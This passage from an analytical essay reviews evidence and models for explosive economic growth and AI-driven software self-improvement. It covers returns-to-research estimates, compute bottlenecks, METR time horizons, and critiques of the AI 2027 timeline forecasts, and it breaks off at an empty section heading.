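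Slow physical processes are a stronger objection. Factories, power stations and mines take years to build, and the fastest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's, which was about 10% a year for long periods and peaked at 15%. They argue that explosive growth needs only twice that peak and that AI could help with the building. However, China could copy technology and buy machines from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do. They also use history to make a rough estimate of the chance that growth will run into a major new limit. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the start of farming and met one such limit, population growth, which implies about a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold. They find the evidence on land, energy and capital ambiguous, but settle on a much lower figure. They think β is probably well above the 0.68 that accelerating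 growth requires, and that a rapid build-up of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if a new limit appeared.

Growth of 30% a year is also far outside experience. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life while output per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these inventions let people produce more labour by investing. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson adds that growth rose from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years and then to 3% within a few hundred, though the earliest figures rest on very poor data. Both replies are good reasons not to rule out another acceleration, but, as Erdil and Besiroglu concede, they don't show that equations fitted to slow growth will still work when growth is ten times faster.

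Erdil and Besiroglu judge five of the nine objections "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth and four "very unlikely". These ratings are consistent with even odds of explosive growth overall, because small chances add up. Five independent objections, each with a 13% chance of being right, would together prevent it about half the time. But Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are not independent, since an AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. This lowers the combined chance that at least one objection is right.

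### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) works out which signs should appear in economic statistics if machines are replacing workers throughout the economy. In its model, technical progress makes information capital (computers and software) more productive at a steady rate, while labour stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production and growth accelerates without limit, whereas below 1 the economy eventually grows only as fast as its labour force.

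In an example with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this example although the rate of innovation is constant. Wages are also growing by 200% a year in year 80, even as capital takes nearly all income.

Nordhaus applied six tests to US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of the signs he tested for, along with several new ones. The table compares his results with those in the July 2026 update.

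| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising faster than output | No | Dropped, could move either way |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes | Two measures mild, one strong |
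| Large productivity gains missing from the statistics | No | Dropped, hard to measure |

In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when about 80% of income goes to capital. At the pace of increase since 2000, the US would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get that high. These dates assume that both shares keep rising at their recent pace, an assumption that would no longer hold if AI began to replace workers quickly.

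The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no decisive evidence" of transformation. Of its 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. Interest rates and electricity generation show mild evidence, but output and output per hour of work are growing at close to their usual rates.

The two indicators that count as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are less convincing than that label suggests, because both are continuing old trends. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it is in the top 5% of the range that data up to 2019 would suggest, with the earlier trend held flat at its 2010 level, so a share that was already rising can qualify by continuing to rise. Data to mid-2026 therefore do not overturn Nordhaus's conclusion. The data are much weaker evidence about the next few decades,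 because in models with bottlenecks most of the acceleration comes at the end.

### Current estimates and economists' forecasts

*Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that some economists credit AI spending with at least half of US growth in 2025, while others find almost no effect. Much of the dispute concerns imported chips and equipment, which statisticians subtract from domestic output. Even the higher figure measures the building of data centres, which adds to output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

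Output that rises while employment falls is better evidence. A Capital Economics economist cited by Fortune (2026) found this pattern in US information and communication industries in the third quarter of 2025 and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that government policies will be costly if that gain never comes. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in only 5.7% of work hours in mid-2025, so national effects could hardly have been large then.

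Most published estimates of how much AI will add to productivity growth over the next decade are modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to as much as 1.3 points from Aghion and Simon Bunel. But Aghion and Bunel start from a list of tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could help with, so estimates like theirs are of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do nearly all work.

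For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for US growth of 2.5% a year, above the official long-run forecast of 1.7%. The researchers then asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and that robots could help in any home or factory. Under that assumption, economists forecast growth of only 3.5%, and the experts as a whole about 4%.

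These answers make sense if "most tasks" still leaves out many tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in half to two thirds of the economy by 2050 would add between one and two percentage points to annual growth, about what the economists expect. Infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would add more than five. The economists also cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the history of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

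## AI software that improves itself

AI research could speed up long before the rest of the economy does. Developers improve AI models by using more chips and better software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data that determine what a model can do with a given amount of computing. Chip factories take years to build, but developers can use better software in their research almost immediately. If AI systems did all the research, each software improvement would help produce the next, even with a fixed number of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that this feedback could compress years of progress into months or less.

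### The doubling rule

Better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort makes software four times as efficient.

To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. When AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so the time a doubling takes, compared with the one before, is

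2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the one before | Time per doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer | 4.8 times the first | never |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | same as the first | never |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 0.35 times the first | about 9 times the first doubling |

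The scale exponent B is 1 − 1/r, so growth is hyperbolic whenever r is above 1. At r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing but never stops.

The rule assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, r still determines whether progress accelerates, but any acceleration is slower. Chan and colleagues use an r of about 1.4 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and find that progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems too high. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and 44 months if it raises the pace by only 41%.

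Progress can still be rapid for a while if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Suppose that efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, that this extra labor makes progress eight times faster at first, and that r is 0.8. Progress then slows to its old pace over about 21 months, during which efficiency doubles 12 times. Those doublings would have taken four and a half years at the old pace.

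### Estimates of r

Much of the later work relies on *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Its best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The paper measures research effort by the number of test runs Stockfish's developers completed each day, and efficiency by how much less computation newer versions needed to play equally well. From 255 observations, it estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

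For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over periods of 4 to 21 years, and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later applied a similar method to language models. The last column of the table applies the doubling rule to the low end of each range, then to the high end.

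| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.16 to 0.67 times |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 2.3 to 0.60 times |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.86 to 0.55 times |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 8.5 to 0.63 times |
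| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | 0.96 to 0.62 times |

Three of the five ranges include 1. For computer vision, progress keeps slowing down at the low end of the range, while at the high end efficiency becomes infinite after three times as long as the first doubling takes. A forecaster with this range can't say whether progress will speed up or slow down, so any singularity date calculated from the central estimate assumes an acceleration that the data don't establish.

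The central estimates may also be too high. The estimate for computer vision almost matches the result of a shortcut that divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, the only one of these programs with detailed data, the shortcut gives 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. If the other estimates were too high by the same factor, all but the one for logic problems would fall below 1.

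Other studies add limited support because they reuse earlier estimates. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden), both published by the research organisation Forethought, draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch AI's *GATE* model also takes its value of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues.

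Known sources of error could make estimates of r too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the research effort. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher. Developers were also buying far more chips during the same years, and some algorithms bring large gains only in very large models. Chan and colleagues warn that r would therefore be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

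It is also unclear what software efficiency should measure. Most models represent software progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers, but Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability. In its model, better software gets more research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

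### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If experiments are essential and the number of chips is fixed, millions of additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so a large increase in computing per employee would suggest that firms can easily substitute one for the other. With their first model, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, computing is not a bottleneck, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

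Their second model counts how many experiments a firm can run at the size of its newest models, which required more computing power as the models grew. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments. For any elasticity below 1, an explosion would require progress to get easier as software improves, so that even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

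Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most firms, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The results depend on how this fraction changed over time, not on its exact value. In the second model, the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

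Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. There is no such gain in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the newest AI models equally, and a full-size experiment still takes as many chips as before. Eth and Davidson's argument therefore works only if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will happen in large AI models. Researchers already make some predictions this way, but Chan and colleagues think the data are too limited to show whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

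A bottleneck might also take effect only after a large acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress about 30-fold if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is about 0.83. Ten years of progress would then take four months. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on researchers and computing, the limit would be only twofold.

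Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly 1, at which a shortage of computing slows progress but never stops it. They estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of developers' research spending. Adding AI researchers then increases only the remaining third of the inputs, so r has to be above 3 instead of above 1. None of their central estimates of r is that high.

### How much AI speeds up research now

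AI already does much of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's research organisation used the equivalent of 3.1 workdays of AI labour for each workday of a human researcher, while people still set priorities and judged the results. This ratio measures the amount of AI labour used in research. Progress could have sped up by much less than a factor of four, because some of that labour may be of little value and experiments still take time.

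Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. People judge their own productivity poorly, and a person who writes code four times as fast doesn't necessarily make discoveries four times as fast.

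Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that such acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points. Even if productivity rose fourfold over the same period, the gain was only about 9% per point.

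The 15% threshold depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in effort, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same fourfold gain would be enough. If productivity only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over 18 months may understate the latest gains.

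These measurements show that AI is contributing more and more effort, but r depends on how much progress the additional effort produces. To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies and how much the companies spend on staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending on AI labour, but they quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If that growth sharply raised total effort while efficiency kept growing at its old rate, that would be evidence of a low r.

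### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that the case for it is far too weak. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits stop rapid growth, and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

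The computer chip is one of his main examples of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research productivity fell 18-fold, so keeping up that pace took 18 times as much effort. Output doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of roughly 5 by the shortcut method. Even a third of that is above 1, so progress can accelerate while research productivity falls, provided that the improved product does the research.

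Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing includes chess ratings, which rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Erdil and colleagues treat every 99 rating points as a doubling of Stockfish's efficiency, so a steady rise in the rating is exponential growth in efficiency. Models of r require only a measure of efficiency, which has a clear meaning, rather than a scale of intelligence. Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who claims that a millionfold gain in efficiency makes a machine a million times as intelligent.

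Thorstad illustrates a bottleneck with an algorithm in which only nine tenths of the work can be sped up. That algorithm could still run up to ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they found no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow research.

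Thorstad is more convincing about how long the acceleration would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in what people design, citing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of a field can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The estimates of r can't show this either, because they come from past gains in efficiency. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know how much progress would come first.

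### Ceilings on efficiency

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling rule reaches the lower limit, a millionfold gain, after 37 months, when progress is ten times faster than at the start. It reaches the upper limit only four months later, when progress is about 460 times faster than at the start. A higher limit therefore greatly increases the total gain and the peak rate of progress but takes only slightly longer to reach.

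Some parts of the software have much less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as fast. If AI improves some algorithms but not others, progress may come in a spurt that ends when the unimproved ones account for most of the computation.

Training time could slow progress even earlier. When progress becomes ten times faster in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency has grown about 360-fold, far below Davidson and Houlden's lower limit. But by then efficiency is doubling about every two weeks, while the longest training runs now take three months or more. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

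## The length of tasks AI can do and the AI 2027 forecast

Estimates of r measure how efficiently software uses chips. To forecast what AI will be able to do, researchers also need a measure of ability. Many use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Unlike a test score, which stops at 100%, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, so forecasters can extend it to any value. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people in 2027. One of the curves its dates are based on reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years.

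### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

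chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^k)

Here L is the length of the task, H is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be half an hour.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually work several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent can do it.

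### A trend measured with changing tasks

The doubling time of the horizon depends on the period and on the set of tasks.

| Published | Set of tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 170 tasks | since 2023 | 165 days |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days |
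| November 2026 | new, harder tasks | latest trend | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

In January 2026, METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. Horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Between a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and GPT-5, released 21 months later, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks, a doubling time of 5.2 months, and 59-fold on the revised ones, a doubling time of 3.6 months.

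Horizon estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. An agent that completes nearly every task also leaves few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

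Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used longer tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found horizons of up to 27 hours in public models. They also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

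Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the length of a task made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when horizons passed through that range, but not the growth from one hour to 27 hours.

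### A hyperbola that only seemed to fit

In 2025 a blogger fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola to METR's data. The hyperbola was

H = A / (t₁ − t)^q

where t₁ is the date of the singularity and q is 1/B. With q = 2, or B = 0.5, the hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential. The blogger concluded that people should perhaps expect something like a singularity soon.

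A critic read the code and found the comparison unfair. The blogger had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both curves' errors in the horizons. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 30 times as large as a 10% error on a four-minute horizon, and squaring makes it count 900 times as much. In logarithms, the two errors count equally. The exponential fit therefore gave old, weak models as much weight as new ones, but it lost a comparison that depended almost entirely on the newest models.

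When the critic fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted much better when the critic fitted both curves to logarithms. The blogger accepted the correction. In a similar comparison for models released up to March 2025, METR had also found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

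However, the critic also found that a double exponential was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the same data, and that an S-curve, which has more adjustable parameters, fitted slightly better. The double exponential implies much faster growth after 2025 and the S-curve much slower growth, so good evidence against one hyperbola did little to narrow the forecast.

### Ten per cent off every doubling

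Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the main timeline forecasts for *AI 2027*. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In their simpler method, they started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought the horizon would have to reach ten years, and Jurkovic six weeks. They gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

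The forecasters described this second curve in words. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out its equation. If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T · (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling. The forecasters' central estimate of T was 4.5 months, which puts the singularity 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029. Solving for the horizon gives

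H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/(10T))^6.58

This is a hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so 2^(−B) = 0.9 and B is about 0.15. The feedback is weak, since the horizon has to grow about 96-fold before its growth rate doubles. The singularity is close only because the horizon starts out growing so fast.

The starting horizon H₀ does not affect the date of the singularity. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that the curve could start at one nanosecond and still pass a trillion years before the end of 2029. The table, which counts 2,000 working hours as a year, shows how little the starting and target horizons affect the forecast date.

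| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | Time if each takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks (250 hours) | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks (250 hours) | 46 | 44.6 months | 17 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 44.8 months | 20 years |

A Reddit user tried the same thing in the forecasters' simulation, which draws the first doubling time at random. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

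This test is slightly unfair to hyperbolic growth. In the standard equation, a shorter horizon also grows more slowly, so at 15 nanoseconds a doubling would take about 16 years. The forecasters' model used the same first doubling time for any starting horizon. But the test shows that the forecast depends almost entirely on two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. First doublings of 2.5 and 9 months, the ends of the forecasters' 80% range, put the singularity after 25 and 90 months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, changing the 10% to 15% or 5% puts it after 30 or 90 months. The original simulation varied the first doubling time but kept the 10% fixed.

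### The case for the curve and the replies

The forecasters' main argument for shorter doublings was that the longer tasks get, the fewer new skills they require. They guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Both steps take about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about one half, so the guess is at least consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. titotal doubted the guess. An amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job usually requires someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

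The forecasters also cited the faster trend since 2024, but a single change to a faster exponential would explain that equally well. To show how little the data limited the possible forecasts, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's figures, each with three adjustable parameters, and saw hardly any difference in fit. One was the forecasters' hyperbola with a reduction of 8.4% instead of 10%, which became infinite before 2030. The other had a growth rate that rose in equal steps, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

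The simulation also sped up progress on every curve to account for AI's help with research, so even the "exponential" option accelerated. When titotal ran this part backwards, progress came out 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors and accepted some of its criticisms, though he disagreed about method. He agreed to drop one argument for acceleration and conceded that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. His next version let the 10% vary and put the arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later, with a median of 2030 in the method he preferred. That method used the horizon curve up to a lower threshold, then added guesses for how long further obstacles would take. By titotal's count, the curve still accounted for about 18 of the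 method's 42 months.

The forecasters' model stopped using the curve at the threshold, so they never claimed that horizons would become infinite in 2029. This is a good defence of Jurkovic's six-week threshold, which the curve reaches 16 months before its singularity. It is a weaker defence of Lifland's ten-year threshold, which the curve reaches only eight months before the singularity, when much of the acceleration comes from the approach to infinity.

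### Which curve the later data favour

The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The table extends it by 20 months on three assumptions.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 7 hours |
| Each doubling takes 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| The first takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter | 48 hours |
| METR's measurement on new tasks | 27 hours |

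The trend in the March 2025 paper, a doubling every seven months, was much too slow. The measured 27 hours is closer to a steady doubling every 4.5 months than to the *AI 2027* curve. But the measurement can't rule out either, because in January the upper end of METR's range for a leading model was still 2.3 times the central estimate, and the tasks have changed since. A weak acceleration is very hard to see this early, as with the three curves that start alike.

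The faster versions did badly. On the *AI 2027* curve, with Jurkovic's central values and the allowance for AI's help with research, the 80% horizon passed six weeks in mid-2026. In November, public models were at 27 hours even by the easier 50% standard. The simplest description of the record so far is an exponential that became steeper around 2024. Nagy and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in older information technologies.

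### What an infinite horizon would be

Under METR's formula, an agent has an infinite 50% horizon if its success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks are. For example, an agent that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, even though it would fail 40% of the time.

A very large horizon may also come from a small change in reliability. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. It completes half of all 69-hour tasks. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the horizon is 693 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. When the error rate falls towards zero by the same amount every year, the horizon follows a hyperbola with B close to 1, even though the agent's reliability is only improving steadily. Ord's example of a machine that stops failing works in the same way.

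The *AI 2027* forecasters considered a related argument, that an AI better than people at everything should handle tasks of any length. They weren't convinced, because METR measures how often an agent succeeds, not whether it beats a person, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. titotal added that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means completing tasks that would take a person forever.

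In practice the measure will stop working long before then. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. To measure the length of a ten-year task directly, METR would have to pay someone to work on it for ten years. An extremely large horizon would therefore mainly show that an agent had completed all the tasks METR could set, and the number would be a guess.

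### Tests and real work

Critics object that even moderate horizons exaggerate what AI can do. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and points out that in May 2026 METR's tasks were far from exhausted at a required success rate of 80% or 95%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were too few and not typical of the profession. METR itself has listed many of the differences between its tasks and real jobs. For example, in the tasks, a program scores the results and nobody has to deal with colleagues.

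OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The hours are not directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to the project and OpenAI's researchers know theirs, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

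In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied, though it grew fast at lower success rates. In March, the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to treat 27 hours as the length of job people can hand to an AI, but a weaker reason to expect progress to slow.

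### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model around the start of 2026. It forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, a milestone called the "automated coder". The model initially used time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better software, reaching that milestone would take.

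In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newer models and METR's revised tasks. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that different views about acceleration lead to vastly different dates. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months,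 and the required uplift at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This curve has no singularity, and raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months.

The starting uplift is very uncertain, because staff surveys give much higher figures than controlled studies. In their overall forecasts, the three authors gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an automated coder. In Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter simplification of their model, described in METR's *Notes* in February, AI was doing 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

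### The November 2026 revision

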